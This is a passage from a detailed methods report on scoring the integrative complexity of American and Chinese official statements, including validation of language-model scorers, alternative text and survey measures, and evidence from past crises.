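In 2024 a research team instead used one type of model for both languages. Hand-scored passages are scarce, so the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to generate more English training material. A multilingual version of RoBERTa, an older language model, converted each passage into numbers, and a smaller neural network learned to predict the complexity score from them. Multilingual models of this kind tend to give similar numbers to similar meanings in different languages, so what the network learns from English can also apply to Chinese.

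In English, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of .62 with human scores. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it doesn't assume that the seven levels are equally far apart. The team then applied a copy of the English-trained network to Chinese. With no Chinese training examples, the correlation was .31, better than the .17 from a network with random settings but too low to be of much use. Training the network on a small number of Chinese examples raised the correlation to .73.

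The increase from .31 to .73 is the most useful result for anyone planning to score Chinese statements. It suggests that some of what a model learns from English applies to Chinese, but that hand-scored Chinese texts are still necessary. The .73 doesn't show that Chinese is easier to score than English, because the two tests used different passages.

The team also predicted the two kinds of complexity separately. For elaborative complexity, which develops one view in many ways, the correlation was .60 in English and .73 in Chinese after training. The model did worse on dialectical complexity, which weighs opposing views and is the part of the score that has most to do with a rival's point of view. The correlation there was .51 in both languages.

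### Asking a language model

A large language model such as GPT or Claude can score a passage without a dictionary or a training set. The researcher puts the scoring rules and the passage into a prompt and asks for a score. In principle, the model can use the meaning of the whole passage, and so treat missiles aimed at allies and missiles aimed at American forces as the same danger.

Most of the recent evidence concerns other qualities of a text. The closest test is *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), including Tetlock. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate 55,463 short explanations that people had written for their forecasts of world events between 2011 and 2015. It rated each explanation from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning, including dialectical and elaborative reasoning. Scoring everything cost about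 $400. A human coder working at two or three explanations a minute would have needed 300 to 460 hours to score them for integrative complexity alone.

Karvetski and colleagues combined the ratings into one score and compared it with a score built from older tools, including LIWC and AutoIC. The language model's score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and the older tools' score at .06. For forecasters' average accuracy over a season, the correlations were .51 and .39. (Here too, averaging removes noise and raises the figures.)

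The study tested whether the language model's ratings predicted good forecasts. It did not compare them with the scores of trained complexity coders, so it doesn't show that language models measure integrative complexity better than AutoIC does. The statistical procedure gave the rating for dialectical reasoning a weight of zero in the combined score. Karvetski and colleagues call the two ratings preliminary indicators and distinguish them from the full seven-point scale. Their prompt also defined dialectical reasoning partly by terms like "however" and "on the other hand", which may have encouraged the model to look for the same words as AutoIC.

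The study is more useful for judging how stable such ratings are. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with a kappa of .59 across the sixty patterns, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Human coders of integrative complexity need .85 to qualify, although they use a different scale. When Karvetski and colleagues made small changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns or leaving their names out of the answer, between 82 and 95 percent of GPT-4o's ratings stayed the same. Only 60 percent stayed the same when they asked about each pattern in a separate prompt. A researcher who asks for integrative complexity alone may therefore get different scores from one who also asks for dialectical and elaborative complexity in the same prompt.

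Researchers have also used language models to measure other constructs. Bronlet (2025), in *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences*, had a model score sentence completions for ego development, a theory of how people mature in their understanding of themselves and others. Integrative complexity grew out of similar tests. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) uses language models to grade populism in leaders' speeches. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, use them to locate policy positions in political texts, and report that the models do this better than human experts.

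A model that scores policy positions well may not score complexity well, and its skill with positions might even be a reason for concern. A complexity score shouldn't depend on which side the writer is on, but if a model is very good at detecting an official's position, that position could influence the score.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question whether human scores should be the standard. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers followed the same instructions for yes-or-no coding tasks from fourteen political science studies. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree with each other about the same texts that divided the people. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement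 improved among both models and people.

Some disagreements over integrative complexity probably have this cause. The practice paragraph on wartime medicine is ambiguous for anyone, and the answer key now accepts either a 3 or a 4, so it would be unfair to mark a model down for choosing one over the other. But Nakamura and colleagues deliberately did not discuss difficult cases before coding, so that the human coders would have no information the models lacked. Coders of integrative complexity, by contrast, practice until they agree closely with an expert, so matching them on seven levels is a harder test than matching three people who have only read the instructions.

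### Checking a scorer in both languages

None of these results justifies running a language model on ten thousand official statements and publishing the averages. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (Bunt, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which GPT-4's F1 ranged from .059 to .969 depending on the task. This range suggests that good results for policy positions are weak evidence of how well a model will do on integrative complexity, or on Chinese briefings about AI.

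Bunt and colleagues offer a template for checking a prompt. For each of three tasks, such as finding reported speech in online diaries, they had 1,500 hand-coded texts. They used a third to develop the prompt and kept the rest for a final test. Holding texts back matters because a researcher can keep rewording a prompt until it happens to fit the texts used to develop it.

For US-China statements, trained coders would need to score a sample of the documents in each language, reading the Chinese ones in the original. A random sample would contain very few passages at level 5 or above, so the researcher should add more of them and report results separately for each level. Some bilingual coders should score passages in both languages to check that a Chinese 3 means the same as an English 3. As with two human coders, the average gap between the model's scores and the coders' scores matters as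 much as the correlation, because a model could rank passages well in both languages and still score all the Chinese ones half a point too low.

The same passages should then go through the model several times. Karvetski and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, but that doesn't always remove all variation. Repeated runs show only whether the model's scores are consistent, and consistent scores can still be wrong. Companies also replace their models, so a researcher should record the exact version and rescore the whole series after any change. Otherwise, a shift in scores caused by a new model could be mistaken for an improvement in US-China relations.

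A stricter test is to change the prompt by reordering the seven levels, replacing the examples, or asking for the score before the explanation instead of after it. If these edits change which average is higher, the American or the Chinese, there is no finding to report. The prompt should also repeat the manual's warning that phrases like "on the other hand" are neither necessary nor sufficient for any score.

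The next step is masking, which replaces "Beijing", "Washington" and officials' names with neutral labels. This may reduce the effect of what the model has learned about each government. But stock phrases will still reveal the speaker to a model, as they do to a human coder, and the speech may have been in the model's training data.

A better way to look for national bias is to write pairs of paragraphs with the same structure, one in which an American official defends controls on chips and one in which a Chinese official defends controls on rare earths. Both paragraphs make the same concessions and draw the same connections, so their scores should match. If the American versions score higher on average over many pairs, the model is biased by about the average difference. Scoring the pairs in both English and Chinese would show whether the bias depends on the language.

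Invented pairs are simpler than real statements, so the researcher should also use the hand-scored sample to compare the model's errors on each government's statements. Using models from both countries helps. If an American and a Chinese model differ mainly over Chinese statements, at least one of them is scoring those statements differently from the coders. Agreement between the models is less informative, since they may share much of their training text. The coders can be biased too, which is a reason to recruit them from both countries.

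Different models will still score some passages differently. Nakamura and colleagues propose sending those passages to human coders, who would then spend their time where the instructions are most likely to be unclear. They also calculate bounds that account for the remaining ambiguity. A simple version would compute each government's average twice, once using the lowest score for every disputed passage and once using the highest. If models split between 2 and 3 on 20 of a government's 100 passages, its average could move by 0.2, so a change of 0.1 from one month to the next would not be evidence of a real shift.

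## Choosing among other measures of how a rival is understood

Scoring integrative complexity well takes trained coders, and an official can score high without considering the rival at all. Some of the other methods political psychologists use to study leaders' words take less work because a computer does the counting, and some deal more directly with how a leader regards other countries. All of them measure what leaders express, so testing how accurately leaders understand a rival takes surveys or forecasts.

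### Conceptual complexity

The alternative that takes the least work is conceptual complexity, one trait in the political scientist Margaret Hermann's personality profile of leaders. Software called Profiler Plus searches a leader's speeches and interviews for words that its dictionary lists as signs of nuance, such as "possibly" and "approximately", or of certainty, such as "certainly" and "absolutely". The complexity score is the share of these words that signal nuance. If a minister's interviews contain 120 nuance words and 80 certainty words, the score is 120/200, or .60.

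Only words in the dictionary count, so a short text may have very few scored words. A paragraph with one scored word can only get a 0 or a 1. Suedfeld gives the recommended minimum as 5,000 words, and few readouts are close to that long. Researchers in Hermann's tradition can accept this limitation because they regard conceptual complexity as a stable trait and usually calculate one score per leader. They also compare that score with the leader's self-confidence score, classifying the leader as open to information if complexity is higher and as an ideologue if it is lower.

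A score of .60 means little without other leaders' scores to compare it with. Schafer and Lambert's *Leaders* gives scores for 130 leaders from 34 countries, with norms for American leaders, British leaders and the whole sample, so a researcher would have to compare a Chinese leader with the whole sample.

The ratio does not measure integration or what the nuance is about. An American official who said that "approximately half our suppliers could possibly move to Vietnam" would get a higher score without having considered China's perspective.

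### Computer scores against hand scores in the Georgia-Russia war

In a 2010 study for Canada's defence research agency, Suedfeld asked whether conceptual complexity could replace hand-scored integrative complexity. Hermann cooperated, and texts from both laboratories were scored by both methods. The two scores correlated at .13 for 223 paragraphs from the scoring manual and coders' training exercises, and at .12 for 664 paragraphs from speeches by Muqtada al-Sadr, whose militia fought coalition forces in Iraq, and Hassan Nasrallah, then the leader of Hezbollah.

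The little agreement there was came from the simplest passages. The correlation was .30 among the training paragraphs that experts had scored from 1 to 3, and .01 among those scored 4 or higher. This makes sense because a list of words like "possibly" can help separate flat certainty from mild qualification but can't detect whether a speaker has connected two views.

These correlations are a slightly unfair test of Hermann's method, which was not designed for single paragraphs. If the two methods differed only by random error, a correlation of .12 between single paragraphs would rise to .87 between averages of fifty paragraphs, just as averaging improves AutoIC's agreement with coders. So the low correlations don't show whether the computer scores are merely noisy or measure something else.

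A third comparison bears on that question because it averaged hundreds of paragraphs at a time. It used all 1,255 paragraphs from 49 speeches and interviews that Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, gave between April and September 2008. Suedfeld divided them into four stages: a baseline in early April, a month of growing hostility after Russia shot down a Georgian drone, eleven weeks of internationally mediated negotiations, and the war that began in August. Integrative complexity fell after the drone incident, rose during the negotiations and dropped steeply in the war. Conceptual complexity did not fall after the drone incident. It rose from the baseline through the negotiations, and its fall during the war was not statistically significant.

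Suedfeld concludes that only the hand scores are useful for judging the probability of violence in a particular crisis. The Georgian case supports a narrower claim, that hand scores followed tension as it rose and fell. Integrative complexity was higher in the negotiation stage, which ended the day before the war stage began, so that stage's average would have given an analyst no warning on 6 August. Scores may have dropped in the last days of the negotiations, but an eleven-week average would hide the drop. The evidence also comes from one leader in one war, in a study by a founder of the hand-scoring method.

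For American and Chinese statements on AI, conceptual complexity might suit a profile of Bessent or He Lifeng based on years of speeches, but it's a poor choice for finding out whether their views of each other shifted between September and November.

### The operational code

An operational code is a leader's set of beliefs about how hostile politics is and which methods work. Nathan Leites developed the idea in the early 1950s to study the Soviet leadership, and in 1969 Alexander George turned it into ten questions. Five are about the world, such as whether politics is essentially harmonious or full of conflict, and the rest are about how to act, such as how to choose goals and manage risks.

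Researchers now answer these questions by counting verbs with the Verbs in Context System. For each verb that describes an action toward someone, the system records who acts and whether the action is cooperative or hostile. The index for the first question, P-1, is the cooperative share of the actions the speaker attributes to others minus the hostile share. It runs from −1 (a wholly hostile world) to +1 (a wholly friendly one).

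Suppose a Chinese official says:

> The United States restricts our access to advanced chips, threatens our suppliers, and has punished our engineers. It also supports joint research on AI safety, which we welcome.

The official attributes four actions to the United States. One is cooperative ("supports") and three are hostile ("restricts", "threatens", "punished"), so P-1 is 1/4 − 3/4, or −.50. The fifth verb, "welcome", describes China's own action, so it doesn't affect P-1. It does count toward P-4, the index of how much control the speaker feels over events. P-4 is the share of all actions that the speaker attributes to their own side, which here is 1/5, or .20.

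P-1 is more relevant to rivalry than conceptual complexity is, because it depends on what the speaker thinks others do. But it still misses much of perspective-taking. If the official added that "the United States fears that its chips will end up in our weapons", P-1 would probably stay the same, because fearing is not an action toward anyone, even though this would be the only sentence that describes the American point of view. The standard index also pools everyone outside the speaker's own side, so praise for Brazil can cancel out criticism of Washington. A researcher studying US-China relations should count only the verbs whose subject is the rival.

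Researchers have applied the method to both American and Chinese leaders. In *Profiling the President*, White combines it with Hermann's trait analysis to explain Donald Trump's foreign policy decisions. *An Operational Code Analysis of China's National Defense White Papers* (2018) treats official documents from 1998 to 2015 as evidence of the shared beliefs of three generations of Chinese leaders.

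The most detailed Chinese application is *Prospect theory, operational code analysis, and risk-taking behaviour* (Feng and He, 2018), which tries to explain why Xi backed down in two crises in 2014. In July, China withdrew an oil rig from waters that Vietnam also claims, a month ahead of schedule. In August, after a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane, China protested but went on to negotiate rules for such encounters. Feng and He draw on prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risks when they think they are winning and take risks when they think they are losing. On this account, Xi was willing to compromise because he felt in control.

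Their evidence is the P-4 index. In 73 of Xi's speeches, it was .11 higher in 2014 than in the years before he took power, a statistically significant rise. For Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, it fell from .28 in 2011 to .14 in 2012, when China took a hard line in island disputes with Japan and the Philippines.

The pattern fits the theory, but it also has simpler explanations. P-4 rises whenever leaders talk more about what their own country is doing, and a president has more of that to talk about than a vice president. The 2014 figure also includes speeches Xi gave after the rig had gone, so it can't show what he felt when deciding to withdraw it. The 2012 figure for Hu comes from only six speeches. Feng and He's description of their argument as a "plausibility probe" seems about right.

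They worked from the Chinese foreign ministry's English translations, but a method based on verbs depends heavily on the translator's choices. The Chinese verb *yaoqiu* can be translated as "request" or "demand", and a coder might count the first as cooperative and the second as hostile. Scoring the original Chinese avoids that problem but raises others. Özdamar (2017), in *Leadership Analysis at a "Great Distance"*, found that the rule of coding only transitive verbs sometimes clashed with Turkish and Arabic sentence structure. Chinese would probably cause trouble too, because official Chinese often leaves out the subject, so the coder has to infer who is acting, and a word like *hezuo* can mean either "cooperate" or "cooperation" without changing form.

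### Motives and enemy images

Other coders assess what a leader wants by counting phrases per 1,000 words that express a desire for achievement, power over others, or affiliation (warm relationships). Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison (2019), in *Leaders of the Chinese Economy*, scored 400 paragraphs by Chinese leaders and executives this way. Most of the paragraphs were about dealings with the United States or the wider world. Xi and Premier Li Keqiang, speaking about the economy, averaged 7.3 references to achievement and 1.3 to power, while executives of the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE averaged 5.1 references to power.

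Such numbers are hard to interpret. Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison suggest that Xi and Li may not have seen the United States as an economic threat to Communist Party rule, or may have been preoccupied with unrest at home. The low power score fits both explanations, although they imply very different things about how Beijing saw Washington.

Of the three motives, affiliation is closer to empathic concern than to perspective-taking, since coders count sympathy, friendly feeling and courtesy. In one of the study's examples of affiliation, a Chinese speaker thanks the other side for its sympathy over the missing Malaysia Airlines flight. Power references may be more useful, as a second warning sign, because Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison report that these references often rise as integrative complexity falls before or during outbreaks of violence.

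Enemy-image coding directly records whether a text presents the rival as hostile in its aims, comparable in strength, and disciplined, with no internal disagreements. Coders can also note how the speaker explains the rival's good behavior. In the 1960s the political scientist Ole Holsti found that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, attributed friendlier Soviet conduct to weakness rather than goodwill, so no Soviet concession could improve his opinion of Moscow. A coder could look for the same reasoning in American reactions to a Chinese proposal on AI safety, which would show how open an official is to evidence about the rival. But a hostile image is sometimes correct, and the coding can't show when it is.

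### Comparing guesses with what people really think

Governments don't supply a record of what they really believe, but survey researchers can collect one from ordinary people. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reports an experiment in which 839 Americans first rated the danger of either climate change or illegal immigration from 0 to 100. Half then rated how much each of nine possible harms, such as bodily injury, financial loss or a loss of status for their group, worried them personally. The other half guessed how people who worry about the issue would answer. The answers from people in the first half who had rated the danger at 50 or more served as the true views.

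People who worry about climate change do so for different reasons, so the guessers had no single right answer. Landau-Wells therefore reduced the nine ratings to three dimensions, which kept at least three quarters of the variation, and drew a boundary around the worried people's answers. A guess inside the boundary counted as accurate, because a worried person could plausibly have given it. For guesses outside, Landau-Wells measured the distance to the boundary.

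The region was large, so even random answers often landed inside it. To find out how often, Landau-Wells generated 500 sets of random answers for each issue, each the same size as the corresponding group of guessers, and scored them the same way.

Among guessers who shared the belief that the issue was dangerous, 80 percent were accurate on immigration and 86 percent on climate change. Among those who didn't share it, the figures were 60 and 59 percent, no better than chance. On immigration, 237 of the 500 random sets had a higher success rate than this second group. The guessers in this group had evidently tried, since their wrong guesses fell closer to the boundary than random ones, but they had the wrong picture of the people they were imagining.

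Guessers who shared the belief could easily succeed by consulting their own worries. Landau-Wells had assigned people to the two halves at random, so these guessers could just as well have been among those describing their worries. Guessers who saw no danger had no such worries to consult. Political allegiance doesn't explain the gap, since sharing the belief still multiplied the odds of an accurate guess by two to three after Landau-Wells adjusted for party or ideology. Asking people to think about the worried group's emotions first made no significant difference.

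If the same thing happens between governments, an American official who regards chip controls as a harmless precaution will struggle to work out why they alarm a Chinese planner, however hard the official tries. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the guessers were imagining fellow Americans in a survey, with no rivalry or deception involved. The groups were also fairly small, at about 105 people for each combination of issue, role and question order, so a modest ability to beat chance could have gone unnoticed. On the other hand, guessing the views of one leader should be harder than giving any of a wide range of acceptable answers.

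Researchers could adapt the design to AI by asking Chinese and American specialists to rate their own fears about the other country's AI policy and to guess the other group's ratings. Serving officials would be unlikely to answer candidly, so the results would describe specialists, who may understand the other country better than their governments do.

### Forecasting the rival's next move

Forecasts can be checked against what the rival does, so nobody has to reveal private beliefs. Landau-Wells suggests that scholars of international relations learn from forecasting researchers, who treat accurate judgment as rare and don't assume that effort will produce it.

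Suppose Washington announces new chip restrictions, and an American analyst gives a probability of .7 that Beijing will only protest, .2 that it will limit mineral exports, and .1 that it will suspend the AI dialogue. The Brier score, named after a meteorologist, measures how far these probabilities were from what happened. It assigns 1 to the option that occurred and 0 to the others, squares the difference between each of these numbers and the forecast, and adds the squares. If Beijing limits mineral exports, the score is

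(.7 − 0)² + (.2 − 1)² + (.1 − 0)² = .49 + .64 + .01 = 1.14.

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong option, so lower is better. A forecaster with no information who gives each option a one-third chance scores .67 whatever happens, which is better than the analyst did. If Beijing had only protested, the analyst would have scored .14.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the probabilities are right, the analyst's average score over many similar cases will be .46. An analyst with the same beliefs who claimed to be certain of a protest would score 0 in seven cases out of ten and 2 in the other three, for a worse average of .60.

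A single bad score shows very little, since an event with a probability of .2 should happen one time in five. A fair test needs dozens of questions with clear deadlines and options that don't overlap. The question about Beijing would need a rule for how to score the answer if China both protests and limits exports, and another for a response that nobody listed.

Good forecasts don't prove understanding either. If Beijing nearly always answers new restrictions with only a protest, anyone who has noticed the pattern can score well without knowing what Chinese leaders fear. Researchers should therefore compare each analyst with a simple forecast based on past frequencies and give credit only for the improvement. They could also ask analysts to forecast what the rival will say, such as whether the next Chinese readout on AI will mention chip controls. Forecasting the concerns a government will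 raise comes closer to perspective-taking than forecasting its next trade measure.

### Matching the measure to the question

Hand-scored integrative complexity is the best-supported text measure for following changes from month to month, provided that coders also note whether the rival's view appears and how the speaker treats it. P-1, restricted to the rival's actions, is a reasonable second measure because it shows whether a more complex text is also less hostile. Neither can show that an official understands the rival correctly, so at least one of the last two measures in the table should accompany them.

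| Measure | Input | What it captures | Cost | Language coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity, by hand | At least five paragraphs per entry | Recognition and connection of several dimensions or views | High: trained coders | Any language the coders read | High scores possible without considering the rival |
| AutoIC | Passages or whole documents | An estimate of integrative complexity from listed words and phrases | Low | English | Errors that repeat with a speaker's style |
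| Conceptual complexity | 5,000 words or more per leader | A leader's usual balance of nuance and certainty | Low | English dictionary; translations for other leaders | No match with tension in the Georgian case |
| Operational code (P-1) | Speeches with many action verbs | How friendly or hostile others' actions appear | Low with software | Mainly English; official translations for Xi and Hu | No credit for describing a rival's fears |
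| Motive coding | Paragraphs from speeches or interviews | References to achievement, power and affiliation | High: trained coders | Any language the coders read | Focus on the speaker's wants, not the rival's |
| Enemy-image coding | Passages about the rival | Hostility and rigidity in the picture of the rival | High: trained coders | Any language the coders read | No way to tell a false image from a true one |
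| Matched surveys, as in Landau-Wells | Self-ratings from one group, guesses from another | Accuracy about the other group's fears | Moderate to high: participants from both countries | Any, with carefully matched translations | Little access to serving officials |
| Forecasts with Brier scores | Probabilities for dozens of clear questions | Accuracy about a rival's behavior or public words | Moderate: months of waiting for outcomes | Any | Good scores possible from habit and past patterns |

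## What complexity scores have predicted in past crises

The main reason to track integrative complexity is the claim that leaders' scores stay level or rise before a confrontation that ends in compromise, and drop substantially before one that ends in fighting. Suedfeld calls this one of the field's most firmly established findings. His explanation is that complex thinking uses up time, energy and attention. Leaders devote more of all three to a hard problem when it first appears, so their scores rise. If the problem gets worse and wears them out, their scores drop and they look for a simple way to end it, which in an international crisis may be an attack.

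Much of the evidence comes from famous crises that researchers scored when they already knew how each had ended.

### Five crises and four wars

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 led to the First World War and the Korean War. The other three ended peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France and Germany quarreled over Morocco, the Berlin blockade of 1948, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 but rose in 1962.

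National style can't easily explain the difference, since some of the same governments and even some of the same leaders appear in both groups. But with only five crises, there are ten ways to pick two, so even if the two wars had the two lowest averages, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The result can reach statistical significance only if each message counts as separate evidence, but messages that one cabinet sends in the same week are bound to resemble each other.

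*War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) examined United Nations speeches about the Middle East by representatives of Israel, Egypt, Syria, the United States and the Soviet Union, drawn from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Complexity was significantly lower in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973. Israel and the United States had the highest scores in peacetime, and Israel's dropped the most before the wars.

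Only Soviet speeches showed no significant drop in complexity. Their scores may have had little room to fall, because a speech made of stock phrases scores near the bottom of the scale even in peacetime. The same could be true of many Chinese statements.

The complexity scores of Arab speeches also did not drop before the war of 1956, according to Dorst's *Psychology and Diplomacy*, a web page that explains the study to players of a board game. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt that year, which the Arab governments did not expect. Suedfeld and colleagues inferred that a sharp drop in only one side's scores might indicate which side was about to attack.

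They also came close to making a forecast when they wrote that low Israeli and Arab scores in 1976 might reflect the civil war in Lebanon or might mean that major fighting was coming "in the near future". Dorst considers the forecast fulfilled because Israel invaded southern Lebanon in 1978. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. The forecast is very hard to prove wrong because it had no deadline and didn't specify who would fight whom.

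### Surprise attacks

Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, followed up the idea about one-sided drops using documents from nine twentieth-century crises that ended in a surprise attack. The attackers' scores were lower two to four weeks before the attack than they had been three months before it. The victims' scores rose in the last few weeks, reaching a higher level one week before the attack than two to four weeks before it, then fell to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack and just afterwards.

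Stewart (2009) reports in *Using Psychological Indicators to Predict Crisis Escalation* that the attacker's complexity score fell in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Argentina before it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of nine scores would fall only about 2 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

The general strain of a crisis doesn't explain the drop well either, because it should have lowered the victims' scores too. More likely, the attacking government had made up its mind and stopped discussing alternatives. In that case, the victim could treat a drop in the attacker's score as a warning, but it would probably be too late to prevent the attack by getting the attacker's leaders to think in a more complex way.

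However, all nine crises ended in an attack, so Suedfeld and Bluck could measure how often scores drop before an attack but not how often they drop without one following. They also knew the date of each attack and counted backward from it. An analyst who sees a rival's scores fall this month can't tell whether an attack is three weeks away or isn't coming.

### Cold War rivals

The closest historical parallel to the United States and China is the United States and the Soviet Union, two nuclear powers that never fought each other directly. Tetlock's 1985 study examined their foreign policy rhetoric from 1945 to 1983. As Stewart summarizes it, more complex rhetoric went with cooperative policies and less complex rhetoric with confrontational ones. The study has an advantage over those of single crises because it covers quiet years as well as tense ones. But it links complexity only to how cooperative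 policy was, since there was no war to predict.

American and Soviet leaders' scores also dropped in the months before each of the two major Berlin crises, but rose again as the crises went on, according to the 2003 review by Suedfeld and colleagues. Neither crisis led to war. A drop can therefore signal a coming confrontation that leaders may still settle.

Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored what Kennedy administration officials said in private and in public before, during and after the crisis. The officials' complexity stayed moderate even at the worst moments, and those who wanted to attack Cuba scored no differently from those who wanted to negotiate. During the crisis, scores first rose as officials grasped how serious the problem was and weighed their options. Scores then fell as the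 options closed and no solution appeared, much as Suedfeld's account of exhausted leaders would predict.

Only President Kennedy and his brother Robert had scores that did not fall. They were also the only members of the group who knew of a secret agreement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. People who can see a way out would plausibly be less worn down, but two people are too few to test this explanation. An observer who had heard only the rest of the group would have seen scores drop and expected war, a day or two before the crisis ended peacefully.

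### Wars without a clear drop

*A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War* (Levi and Tetlock, 1980) compares complexity early and late in the 1941 crisis, using translated records of what Japanese policymakers said to one another as they decided to go to war. These records are unusually good material for testing whether complexity falls before wars, but the paper found only weak evidence that it fell in this case.

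The setting made a larger difference. Officials scored significantly lower on complexity in liaison conferences, where they worked out policy, than in imperial conferences, where they presented it to the emperor for approval. An analyst with only liaison records from the summer and only imperial records from the autumn could have seen complexity rise as Japan prepared to attack Pearl Harbor.

Results can also differ between the two sides of one conflict. Stewart describes a study of Egypt and Israel in the 1970s that measured complexity by mapping how speakers connected their ideas. Sadat's scores predicted the number of cooperative steps Egypt took in the next period, but Israeli prime ministers' scores did not predict the number Israel took.

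Researchers also have to decide when each crisis ended, and they usually do so knowing what came next. At the Munich conference in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, showed comparatively high complexity, and Hitler, who did not, outmaneuvered him. Munich counts as a success for the theory if the crisis ended with the agreement that September, since high complexity went with a peaceful settlement, but as a failure if it ended with the German invasion of Poland eleven months later.

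### Morrison's test on two centuries of leaders

Most of the early studies also came from Suedfeld or Suedfeld's students, notably Tetlock, as Suedfeld acknowledges in a review, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010). Morrison ran a much larger test in a 2024 doctoral dissertation at Suedfeld's university, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, using AutoIC to score American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government from the nineteenth century to the twenty-first. Morrison has worked with Suedfeld, so the test isn't fully independent, but because a program did the scoring, knowledge of how a crisis ended couldn't bias the scores.

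Morrison tested two hypotheses with opposite predictions. The strategic judgment hypothesis is that leaders with high complexity are better at avoiding violence because they are better at solving coordination problems. The standard model of these problems is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Players who meet repeatedly can keep cooperation going by tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. This fails if a player mistakes a punishment for new aggression and retaliates. A leader who can see the rival's side should be less likely to make that mistake. Such a leader can also connect separate issues, for example by answering a military threat with economic sanctions instead of force.

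The demonstration-of-resolve hypothesis is that leaders who score low on complexity avoid violence because they are better at deterring it. The model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who seems certain not to swerve will usually win. A leader who keeps acknowledging the other side's point may look ready to give way, and a rival may then make a series of small gains, none worth a war. A blunt leader may face fewer challenges of this kind.

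To choose between the hypotheses, Morrison needed confrontations that nobody had selected for this purpose, and used two datasets. One was the International Crisis Behavior dataset. The other, by Gibler and Miller (2023), covers about 1,900 militarized confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014 and includes minimum and maximum figures for deaths. In *Data Set Numbers*, Gibler and Miller criticize the common practice of studying only disputes in which soldiers died. Suedfeld and Bluck's sample of nine surprise attacks has a similar limitation.

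After controlling for several other variables, Morrison found that lower complexity was associated with greater reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths on the leader's own side. These results favor the strategic judgment hypothesis. Complexity had no statistically significant relationship with who started the violence or how successful the leader's country was when the crisis ended.

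For anyone who wants a warning of war, the result on who strikes first may be the most important of these. Morrison's main results instead concern how violent a confrontation became. The result on who strikes first wasn't significant, which doesn't prove that there is no effect, but no clear one appeared even in a large collection of texts.

### How large the effects are

An earlier analysis, which Morrison presented in May 2023, drew on 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 leaders and on crises from 1918 to 2019, according to the slides, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*. Morrison examined each crisis from the point of view of each country in it, as NSI's *Cognitive Threat States of Key Actors and the Psychology of International Crises* (2023) explains, so the same crisis could appear more than once. Of the 175 cases, 142 had enough text to score.

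Morrison first tested whether complexity was low before crises began. He or she used a regression to estimate the odds that a crisis would start in each two-month period, based on the leader's complexity two months earlier and controlling for the country and the era of international relations. The coefficient was −1.07 (p = .010). If this was a logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of a crisis were about 2.9 times as high (e^1.07) when the complexity score was one point lower.

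A full point is a very large difference on this measure, since average scores during crises ranged only from 1.29 to 2.58. A drop of 0.2 is more realistic, and it multiplies the odds of a crisis by e^0.214, or 1.24. The 175 cases, spread over three countries and about a century, come to roughly one crisis for every ten two-month periods, so a drop of 0.2 would raise the chance of a crisis in the next period from about 10 percent to about 12 percent.

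Even this may overstate what a change in scores can reveal. The regression controlled for country and era but not for the leader's usual level of complexity. A president who always spoke simply and got into many crises would contribute to the same coefficient, even though their complexity never fell beforehand. So the result could mean that complexity falls before a crisis, or that leaders who speak simply have more crises. A tracker of month-to-month changes works only if the first is true.

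Morrison then looked at scores during crises, this time adjusting for each leader's usual level. Scores were 0.07 lower when a violent act had started the crisis (p = .03) and 0.11 higher when the country faced grave damage or a threat to its existence (p = .01). The second finding fits the early stage of Suedfeld's account, when leaders put more effort into a serious problem, but not the simpler idea that more danger means simpler thinking. Both differences are small enough that a change of speechwriter could hide them.

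For the last analysis, Morrison rated each country's main response to a crisis from 1, for words or inaction, to 4, for violence. After controlling for country and era, a complexity score one point lower was associated with a response 0.81 levels more severe (p = .04), or about 0.16 levels for a score 0.2 lower. But the relationship was no longer significant once Morrison also controlled for whether the crisis began with violence and how serious the threat was. An attack could account for both the lower scores and the more severe responses, because a country that has just been attacked is more likely to fight and its leaders are more likely to talk in simple terms.

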